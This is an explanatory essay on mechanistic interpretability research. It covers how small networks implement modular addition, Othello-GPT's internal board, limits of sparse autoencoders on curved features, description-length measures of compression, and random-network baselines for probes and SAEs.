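$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a candidate answer and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of the circle with frequency $k$. The frequency is how many times the numbers wind round the circle, and its five values were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

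### Evidence that the network works this way

The circles are visible in the weights. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the table that turns symbols into activations, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that lead from the last 512 neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the whole left over. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activity along those ten directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

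They also compared the formula with the network's output. The network gives 113 scores for each of 12,769 sums, more than 1.4 million numbers in all, and the formula with five fitted weights explained 95% of their variance. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new sums fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so whatever the formula left out was making the answers slightly worse. This is evidence against the remaining 5% being a finer pattern of the kind Brown found in Jones's noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others improved it a little.

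This is about as good as evidence for a macro-level structure gets. The description is short, it fits both the weights and the activations, and trigonometry guarantees that it gives the right answer for untested sums. The network also stops adding when the circles are removed, which makes it hard to argue that they are only a convenient way to describe it.

The structure also formed more gradually than the jump in the network's performance suggests. During training, Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do using only the five frequencies, and this measure improved steadily before the jump. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the network's memorised answers. Without such a penalty the network did not grok at all, so its tidy structure depends partly on how it was trained.

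### Two algorithms or one

Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add on a 59-hour clock. The version with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it could not respond to the input. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but then added them by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

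The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4, and their midpoint is in the direction of 8 o'clock. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint is in the direction of 2 o'clock. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 4. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is nearest to, like finding a slice of pizza. This requires only something like an absolute value, which simple neurons can easily compute, and doesn't require multiplying one input by the other.

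The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but near-opposites are still harder, and the network compensates by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the Clock and Pizza methods apart because the methods predict different scores. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. When the researchers restricted the second network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how similarly a score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The responses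 should match under the Pizza method, which uses only the average of the two embeddings. The similarity was 0.99 in this network and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention.

A wrong algorithm can evidently explain three quarters of the variance. Finding circles would not have revealed the mistake, because both networks have them. The second network had three more circles that contributed little to its answers and got only 16.7% of sums right by themselves. A researcher who looked only at the embeddings would have found six clear circles and could not have known which ones the network relied on.

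Researchers determined which program each of these networks was running by examining more than whether its answers were right. Dennett, by contrast, imagined two people who agree on everything a machine does but disagree about which program it is running, and he held that the question has no answer.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) complicates this finding by arguing that, at a more abstract level, Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In the approximate version, each circle narrows down the answer. In the table above, the first circle gives high scores to 3, 4 and 5, and the second to 4, 9 and 11, so only 4 gets a high score from both.

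I see no conflict between the two findings. Both networks narrow down the answer circle by circle but do the arithmetic on each circle differently. Whether to count this as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we need, but each description is right or wrong about a given network regardless of why we ask. Similar methods also appear outside language-style networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

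### Multiplication and other groups

Networks trained to multiply in clock arithmetic at first seemed to use a less intelligible method than those trained to add. Researchers searched them for circles like those used in addition and found every frequency present at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the order in which the researchers had arranged the numbers.

On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every number except 0 is therefore a power of 3, and two of these numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock.) Because the powers repeat after six steps, ordering the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition on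 a clock with six hours.

When the researchers analysed the network in this order, a few frequencies were enough to describe its embeddings, and its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency, even though the same weights had earlier looked patternless. This illustrates the warning that failing to compress data with one code does not prove the data has no structure, since another code might succeed. But the right code here came from two centuries of number theory, and no comparable theory covers most of what a language model does.

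The same idea extends to groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. For a clock, the matrices are rotations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine operations in several groups and concluded that they do it by multiplying such matrices. The network scores a candidate $c$ for the combination of $a$ and $b$ by

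$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the representation and tr is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the three matrices cancel out and the score is as high as it can be. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$ the sum is $2\cos\theta$, so the Clock's scoring rule is a special case.

A group usually has several basic representations. Which ones a network learns varies with its random starting weights, and nobody can yet predict them. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that this algorithm has been proved to work, while the claim that networks use it is an empirical finding. That finding is disputed. Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and concluded that they work with subgroups (smaller groups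 inside the larger one) and not by multiplying matrices. Two careful teams can interpret the same kind of evidence differently, even when the network is small and the task is fully understood.

In some cases, however, mathematics determines how to describe a network, so the description doesn't depend on a researcher's taste. Levine describes a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose output stays the same when a group operation shifts their input. If the function such a network computes also determines its weights, apart from a change of basis at each neuron, then the weights must form representations of the group. Describing them as representations therefore follows from what the network does.

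### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in about 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

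Li et al. (2023) tested whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board by training probes to read the state of each square from its activations. Small nonlinear probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained network. Linear probes did badly until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained them to label pieces "mine" or "theirs" instead of "black" or "white".

Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probes classified one disc as the other player's. If the network used this internal board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone that the network uses its internal board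 to predict moves.

It remains unclear how the network works out the board. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that it relies on many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a player has just moved at the end of a row and the next two squares are occupied, the discs there have flipped. Such a rule is often but not always right, and the network gets the board mostly right by combining many of them. The researchers did not find a compact algorithm in the network, but their results don't rule one out.

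*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the network's behaviour instead. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that tracks positions should allow the same continuations after each list. A network trained on random games did well on this test, but one trained on tournament games did badly, although both nearly always predicted legal moves.

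Othello-GPT could have both a world model and a collection of rules, although people often argue over which it has. The board is a set of macro-level variables, and the interventions are good evidence that the network has these variables and uses them. But the procedure that updates them may have no short description. In the addition network, the variables and the procedure were both simple, but one can be simple without the other.

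### Spheres, rings and other shapes

An SAE describes activations using straight directions, but days of the week lie on a circle, and other concepts may lie on curved surfaces. Researchers call such shapes manifolds. They can test how an SAE handles manifolds by generating artificial activations from known shapes.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, started with points on a circle. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to rebuild every point. But larger SAEs covered the circle with dozens of latents, each active on a short arc. The cause is the same sparsity penalty that favoured "blue square" over "blue" and "square".

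This could waste much of an SAE's capacity. In one simulation, a common curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them would have discovered only 3 million features. But when Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding latents early on. The researchers don't know which case is closer to real networks.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a richer mixture of 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space: six each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once from 3 to 25.

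Bhalla and colleagues say an SAE captures a shape if a small fixed group of latents can rebuild all of it. A line segment needs one direction, a circle or disc two, a torus four and the others three. Capture was best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes into pieces covered by different latents. With more, many overlapping latents responded to each point, which they call dilution. Even the best result can't have been very good, because specifying a point on each of four shapes takes about ten numbers on average, and four latents supply only four.

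In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall using 128 features, half of them line segments and half curved shapes, again added four at a time. For each feature, they took the best-matching part of the dictionary and measured how much of the feature's variance that part could reconstruct. They compared an ordinary SAE with block-sparse methods, which switch whole groups of directions on and off together, and with an earlier method, a mixture of factor analysers.

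| Method | What it assumes about an activation | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analysers | It comes from one shape at a time | 38% |
| Ordinary SAE | It is a sum of separate directions | 53% |
| Three block-sparse methods | It is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes | 93–97% |
| Best possible, given the true subspaces | | 99% |

The SAE recovered scattered fragments of the curved shapes, while the block-sparse methods recovered recognisable circles and spheres. The mixture model found useful subspaces but could not add them together. When Fel and colleagues modified it to do this, its score rose to 88%.

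Each method does well to the extent that its assumption about the data is true. The block-sparse methods assume the same structure the researchers used to generate the activations, so their success is not evidence that real activations have this structure. The SAE's failure is more informative, because it shows that if a network does contain curved structures, an SAE can reconstruct the activations accurately and still give a misleading list of parts. Some disagreements between dictionaries may then come from different ways of dividing the same curve. Even so, Bhalla and colleagues recovered every type of shape by grouping latents according to which ones tended to fire together or exclude one another.

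Fel and colleagues also tried their method on InceptionV1, an image network in which earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. SAEs had added detectors for the angles in between. A single block covered all the angles, and its response traced a closed loop as a test curve turned through a full circle. Three frequencies accounted for 89% of the variation in the response, much as a few frequencies describe the addition network. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE latents were an artefact of the SAE method. That is plausible, but the only known answer here is the angle of the curve in the picture. Nobody has independently established how the network stores that angle, or whether later layers use the loop as a whole or in pieces.

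### From small networks to language models

The addition networks show that training can produce a compact structure that the network uses to compute, but they don't show how often this happens. Each network learned a single task with an exact solution, and at least in the networks that grokked, weight decay removed much of what the solution didn't need. A language model learns many tasks at once, most of which have no exact solution.

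Some of the same structures appear in language models. Fel and colleagues cite several studies that found Fourier patterns in models doing modular addition. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that activations for temperatures and ages lie along smooth lines or curves, and activations for years along a helix. None of the SAEs they trained on this model captured these shapes compactly. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the company where many of these researchers work, gives the example of one latent that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat, each covering one end of the temperature curve.

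But these concepts have an obvious order, and the researchers chose them because they expected to find a shape. Researchers at Anthropic, whom Krakauer and colleagues quote, were struck by the "massive complexity" behind a language model's responses, even in fairly simple contexts. Othello-GPT may be a better guide to language models than the addition networks, because it combines a few dozen clear variables with a tangle of rules for updating them.

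## Measuring compression in trained networks

Researchers can count the bits in a description of a language model even without a known answer to check it against. To meet Dennett's criterion, the description must take fewer bits than a verbatim listing of the network's activations, which anyone with a copy of the network can produce.

An SAE replaces 768 numbers with a list of many thousands, but the list can still have a short description because nearly all of its entries are zeros, which take very few bits to send.

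### What it costs to send an activation

Suppose a sender wants to transmit $n$ activations, each with $d$ entries, to someone who doesn't have the network. At $B$ bits per entry, the verbatim listing takes $ndB$ bits. A sender with an SAE first transmits the dictionary, which holds $D$ directions of $d$ entries each. For each activation, the sender then transmits which $k$ latents are active, how strong each one is, and the error that remains after the receiver has rebuilt the activation. The total is

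$$L = D\,d\,B + n\left[\log_2\binom{D}{k} + kB + E\right]$$

where $E$ is the cost of the error. The SAE's encoder does not appear in the formula because the receiver only has to rebuild activations, which takes the dictionary alone.

In a hypothetical example, an activation has 768 entries at 8 bits each, or 6,144 bits in total. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Identifying the active latents takes about 330 bits and recording their strengths takes 256. The total is about 586 bits, less than a tenth of what it takes to list every entry.

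This figure leaves out the error. Suppose the SAE fails to explain 10% of the variance, and that the entries of both the activations and the error are normally distributed, with equal variance and no correlation within each. A number with a smaller spread takes fewer bits to describe to a given precision, and cutting the variance to a tenth saves $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 10$, or about 1.66 bits. Each entry of the error then takes about 6.34 bits instead of 8.

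| What the sender transmits | Bits per activation |
|---|---|
| Which latents are active | 330 |
| Their strengths | 256 |
| The remaining error | 4,868 |
| Total | 5,454 |
| Verbatim listing | 6,144 |

The SAE now saves only about 690 bits per activation. It explains 90% of the variance but removes only 11% of the bits. An SAE that left more than about 35% of the variance unexplained would save nothing. The dictionary takes about 100 million bits, so using the SAE reduces the total number of bits only after about 146,000 activations. SAEs trained on millions of tokens easily exceed that number, so by Dennett's criterion the activations would contain a real pattern.

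The error belongs in the total if later layers use it, because the SAE has then left out part of what it was supposed to describe. If they don't use it, 586 bits is the fairer figure.

A large saving in bits is good evidence that activations are patterned, but it doesn't show that SAE latents are the pattern. K-means clustering, a simpler method, sorts activations into groups and describes each one by the centre of its group. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that this explained 72% to 87% of the variance in a network's activations, comparable to basic SAEs but less than better ones. Naming one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits. If clusters explained 80% of the variance in the invented example, they would save about 880 bits per activation, more than the SAE saves with a dictionary of the same size.

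### Choosing a dictionary by its bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between SAEs by description length. A researcher decides how much error to tolerate and trains SAEs of several sizes that meet this limit. The researcher then rounds the latents' strengths as coarsely as the limit allows and picks the SAE whose latents take the fewest bits to describe. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the chosen SAE an MDL-SAE, after the minimal description length principle.

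As an example, they used an existing SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, with about 25,000 latents and 65 active per token. At 7 bits per strength, they calculated that its description takes $65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000)$, or 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the verbatim listing. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, sending the other 7% as well would reduce the saving from almost 4,000 bits to about 70, or to about 370 with the shorter way of naming latents.

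They also considered a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, only one of which is active at a time. They report 13,993 bits for it because they multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to identify an entry by the 7 bits for its strength. Their formula requires adding the two, which gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, but by a much smaller margin.

A dictionary with entries only for the activations that occur in the dataset would shorten each activation's description further. In a dataset of a billion activations, identifying one would take 30 bits, but the dictionary would contain a verbatim copy of the dataset. This is like transmitting Dennett's frame F by sending the letter "F", and only counting the bits in the dictionary rules it out.

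In the main experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared SAEs that rebuilt the images equally well. The narrowest SAEs used many latents at once, each standing for a small fragment of a digit, which made the description long because it had to include the strength of each one. The widest SAEs used few latents at once, which looked like whole digits from the dataset, but identifying the active ones took many bits. SAEs of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and their latents stood for pen strokes that several digits share.

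These SAEs worked on images, not on a network's activations, so the strokes are a pattern in handwriting. They are an appealing answer because people also draw digits with strokes. The bit count also covered only the latents. Including the dictionary would favour narrower SAEs, perhaps with shorter strokes.

### When it pays to split a feature

As SAEs grow, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, may split into one for digits and one for letters. Anna's "blue" is likewise broader than Ben's "blue square".

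Ayonrinde and colleagues worked out when splitting shortens the description. Suppose two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each feature, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The table gives the description length for each SAE if each feature is present 10% of the time and the sender encodes each latent separately.

| How often A and B occur together | Two latents: average number active | Two latents: bits | Three latents: average number active | Three latents: bits |
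|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as chance predicts | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Representing two features, A and B, with three latents (A alone, B alone, and both together) always lowers the average number of active latents, so training an SAE for sparsity alone encourages splitting even when the features are unrelated. Splitting shortens the description only if A and B occur together more than about 2.5% of the time. Real SAEs have learned dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts, and those splits might not shorten the description.

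The result depends on encoding the latents separately. A sender who encoded the whole combination at once would need 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second, whichever dictionary they used. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate encoding because people can't keep track of how thousands of latents interact. That is sensible for an explanation, but it makes their measure depend on what suits human readers as well as on what is in the activations.

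They also found that a hierarchical code can be shorter than a flat one. The sender first says whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird, instead of using separate latents for "bird" and "any other animal". The hierarchical code always takes fewer bits, but it sometimes activates two latents instead of one, so a sparsity penalty discourages it.

### A theory of atomic features

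Counting bits can show which of the dictionaries tried so far is best, but not that the network has a dictionary of its own. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) works out what would follow if a network had one.

The definition of atomic features assumes a fixed set of $M$ directions such that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them, each with a nonnegative strength. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sparse combinations never produce the same activation. The atomic features are the strengths along these directions.

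Their first theorem is that the only dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ that rebuilds every activation exactly is the original, perhaps with its directions in a different order. No other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and one with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ features for some inputs. The theorem does allow larger exact dictionaries that use $K$ or more features.

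To illustrate the drawback of a smaller vocabulary, Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is useful until the person wants to describe a tree on its own. They then need another word for "without the sidewalk", so the invented word hasn't saved them any words.

The theorem does not settle whether Anna's or Ben's dictionary is right, because it requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, at strengths that vary freely. In the example of coloured shapes, red and blue never occur together, and every blue square produces the same activation, so Ben can represent blue squares with one latent. If pictures could be faintly blue and strongly square, or the reverse, their activations would spread out between the two directions, and a single latent could no longer rebuild them all. Which dictionary is right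 would then depend on how the activations vary rather than on preference.

Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist. Its conclusion is so strong that one might even take it as evidence against the postulate. They therefore looked for predictions to test.

Real SAEs are too small to contain every atom, and they only approximate the activations. A second theorem shows that a small dictionary still recovers the most common atoms if the number of active latents is set correctly. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered if it occurs often enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. This guarantee is weak because, if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the size of the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms sure to be in it. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the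 theorem guarantees.

The theorem led to three predictions:

- Many features in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs should contain both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for search and comparison. They used 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two directions as a match if the angle between them was less than about 45 degrees.

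About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% matched across SAEs trained on different texts. The baseline for that comparison, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions along which data vary most and never exceeded 15%. The researchers tested the third prediction on hierarchies of first letters, places and species, and the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at every level.

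These results are hard to reconcile with the view that SAE features keep splitting into finer ones as the dictionary grows. But "many" is the only quantity given in the predictions, so it isn't clear how low the figures would have to be to refute the theory. The matches are also loose. Two directions 45 degrees apart are far closer than chance would explain in a space of thousands of dimensions, but half the squared length of one is perpendicular to the other. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can also learn different features.

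Peng and colleagues expected that a broad feature might disappear as an SAE grew and return when it grew larger still. This seemed to happen with inputs beginning with "a". In the smallest SAE, one latent responded to 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent responded to only 24%, because another latent responded to most of them instead. In the largest SAE, the figure was 95%. However, the smaller SAEs were allowed fewer active latents per text than the largest, and the dip disappeared when the researchers removed this difference. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

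The largest SAEs for the two models also had about 11,000 features in common, judged by which texts activated them. These included features for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. Shared atoms would explain this, but so would training both models on text about the same world. The tests used the lists of numbers that embedding models output, so they couldn't show whether any later computation relies on the atoms.

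### Splitting that the method guarantees

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that SAEs with the usual penalty on total activation strength split hierarchies regardless of what the network does. Under this penalty, the best dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is.

To see why, suppose a network has one direction for "dog" and another for "labrador", each of length one, and adds the two when the input is about a labrador. An SAE with these two latents has a penalty of 2, because each is active at strength 1. If the labrador latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, the dog latent can stay inactive for labradors. When the original directions are at right angles, the sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. The penalty falls at any other angle too, unless the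 two directions are identical.

This is the same geometry that favoured "blue square", except that here the SAE needs no extra latent. The SAE learns one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the narrow latent has taken over part of the broad one's role. A researcher who looks only at the dictionary might conclude that the network has no general concept of a dog, although this example assumes it has one.

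Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 14 million pairs of latents, none violated it on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most of these violations were hierarchical. So the penalty would produce the absence of hierarchies on the original text in any case, and that absence is weak evidence about GPT-2.

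The penalty also gives splitting no natural stopping point. By the same geometry, the best dictionary, given enough room, has a separate latent for every direction in which any activation lies, so it is close to a lookup table. This applies to an ideal SAE that finds the true minimum of its training objective, which the encoders of real SAEs may not reach. The check also covered only pairs and small groups of latents.

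Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features in a single SAE. The two results are compatible because Peng's SAEs limited how many latents could be active but did not penalize their total strength. Training such an SAE does not favor merging "dog" and "labrador" if the limit leaves room for both. So a researcher's choice of penalty can determine whether a dictionary contains a hierarchy, even when the network is the same.

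In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) compare splitting to a change of resolution, as when "scientist" separates into Einstein and Turing. They distinguish limits on resolution that an analyst imposes, such as dictionary size, from limits that come from what the network has learned. A good analysis would match the imposed limits to the learned ones, but that requires a way to find the network's own resolution, which they leave as a research programme.

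### Shortening the parameters instead

All these methods shorten descriptions of activations, but activations can contain patterns that the network doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a hypothetical network with two inputs that always fall on a complicated curve, though the network processes them as if they were unrelated. Mentioning the curve shortens a description of the activations, but the curve plays no part in what the network computes. The post suggests looking for the features that make the network's whole chain of causes and effects as simple as possible.

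Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) pursue a related idea in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They use a method called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) to decompose a network's weights and try to find the smallest part of its parameters that it needs for each token.

VPD writes each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation extends along one direction, $V_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another, $U_c$. A second network, trained at the same time, estimates which pieces matter for each token. The main network's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly removed. An adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

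This requirement is meant to rule out lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate piece for every training example, each of which gives the right output by itself. This useless decomposition would pass a test that only removed all the other pieces together. It fails when the adversary leaves some of them switched on, because their outputs add to the correct one and make the answer wrong.

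Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many pieces had a recognisable role. For example, one responded to the word "it", and several responded to the opening characters of emoticons.

The decomposition compresses the part of the network in use at a time, but not the network as a whole. In this model, each piece of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers and each piece of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 10,000 pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they replace. Only 205 pieces are in use at a time, and they contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the original matrices.

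When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of pieces available to their decomposition eightfold, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the transcoders they tested, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer does, used nearly every latent they were given. This is some of the best evidence that the network, rather than the researcher, can determine the size of a decomposition, though a stable number of pieces doesn't prove that they are the right ones.

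The short description loses some accuracy. Using only the pieces marked as necessary, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. With 20 steps of search, the adversary could still change the model's predictions moderately, and with 320 it destroyed them. So some pieces that seem unnecessary one at a time are necessary in combination.

The strictness of the test also affects how long a description has to be. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that were enough to produce the model's correct prediction of a closing bracket after "< u , v" when all the others were absent. This account failed completely against the adversary. An account that allowed for an adversary needed 162 pieces for the similar prediction right after "u".

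They also edited one emoticon piece so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They say they chose a favourable case for the edit.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to shorten the description of the computation, and they acknowledge that the parameters in use are only a stand-in for it. Two sets of pieces of the same size could interact in simple or very complicated ways, and nobody yet has a good general measure of the difference.

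### The giraffe

A thought experiment discussed among interpretability researchers shows how much the shortest description of a network's activations can differ from its computation. In it, a network draws whatever animal the user asks for. The first thirty layers interpret the request and produce fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use these numbers to draw the animal, and nothing in them depends on the animal's name.

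If a researcher trains an SAE on the later layers while users ask for many different animals, the SAE will probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". The sparsity penalty strongly discourages latents for the fifty attributes, because all of them vary at once.

The case for the attributes still fails when we count bits. Suppose there are 1,000 animals, each always drawn the same way, and the activations have 768 entries of 8 bits each. The figures below are invented, like those for the SAE above.

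| Description | Bits to state it once | Bits per drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty directions, one per attribute | 0.31 million | 400 |
| A thousand directions, one per animal | 6.14 million | 10 |
| Fifty directions, plus a list of each animal's attributes | 0.71 million | 10 |

The description that uses the thousand animals becomes better than the one that uses the fifty attributes after about 15,000 drawings, and the gap widens with more data of the same kind. The third description is better than either once there are more than about a thousand drawings. It treats "giraffe" as shorthand for a setting of the fifty attributes, so it contains what the network uses. An ordinary SAE can't express this description because it has only one layer of directions. But even this description includes the names of animals, which the later layers don't use.

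If someone sets the fifty attributes by hand to describe a unicorn, the later layers produce a picture of one, even if no training picture contained a unicorn. A dictionary of attributes already covers this case, which is missing from a dictionary of animals.

Unlike this network, a language model does thousands of unrelated things, most of them rarely. An SAE with limited room for each thing might do better by representing fifty reusable attributes than a thousand separate animals. "Giraffe" may also be a proper unit elsewhere in the same network, because the early layers have to get from an animal's name to its attributes and could use a direction for "giraffe" to do it.

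## Random baselines and retraining: does the pattern come from the network or the method?

The patterns a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a network's drawing layers, such as "giraffe", depend on the network, the animals people asked for, and the sparsity penalty. Researchers use two controls to separate these influences. In a random baseline, they run the same analysis on an untrained network or randomize part of the method. In retraining, they repeat the analysis on the same network from a different random starting point.

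### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon after giving it the task of judging the emotions of people in photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and a standard analysis tests each cube separately for a signal that tracks the task. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, 50,000 tests on a dead fish will produce about 50 false alarms. Statisticians had corrections for this, but common analyses at the time left them out.

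*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. They tested many components at a threshold that a component would pass by chance one time in twenty, and some passed. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations.

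A probe trained on the same random activations also did better than chance, and no such correction explains this result. The probe probably succeeds because even a random network gives each word its own fixed list of numbers. The average over a sentence then still reflects which words it contains, so a probe can use the sentiment already in the text, for example by learning that "terrible" goes with bad reviews.

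The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many random copies of the same design, and not with guessing. If $B$ random copies are analysed in the same way, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. For the latitude and longitude of places, they used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token in the network. The embeddings alone explained about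 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

These results show that a probe's accuracy combines what the network has computed with what was already in its input, so only the excess over a random copy's accuracy is evidence of computation. BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech.

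### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made several untrained versions of each. One had random weights with the same mean and variance as the originals, another also kept the trained embeddings, and a third was the model before training.

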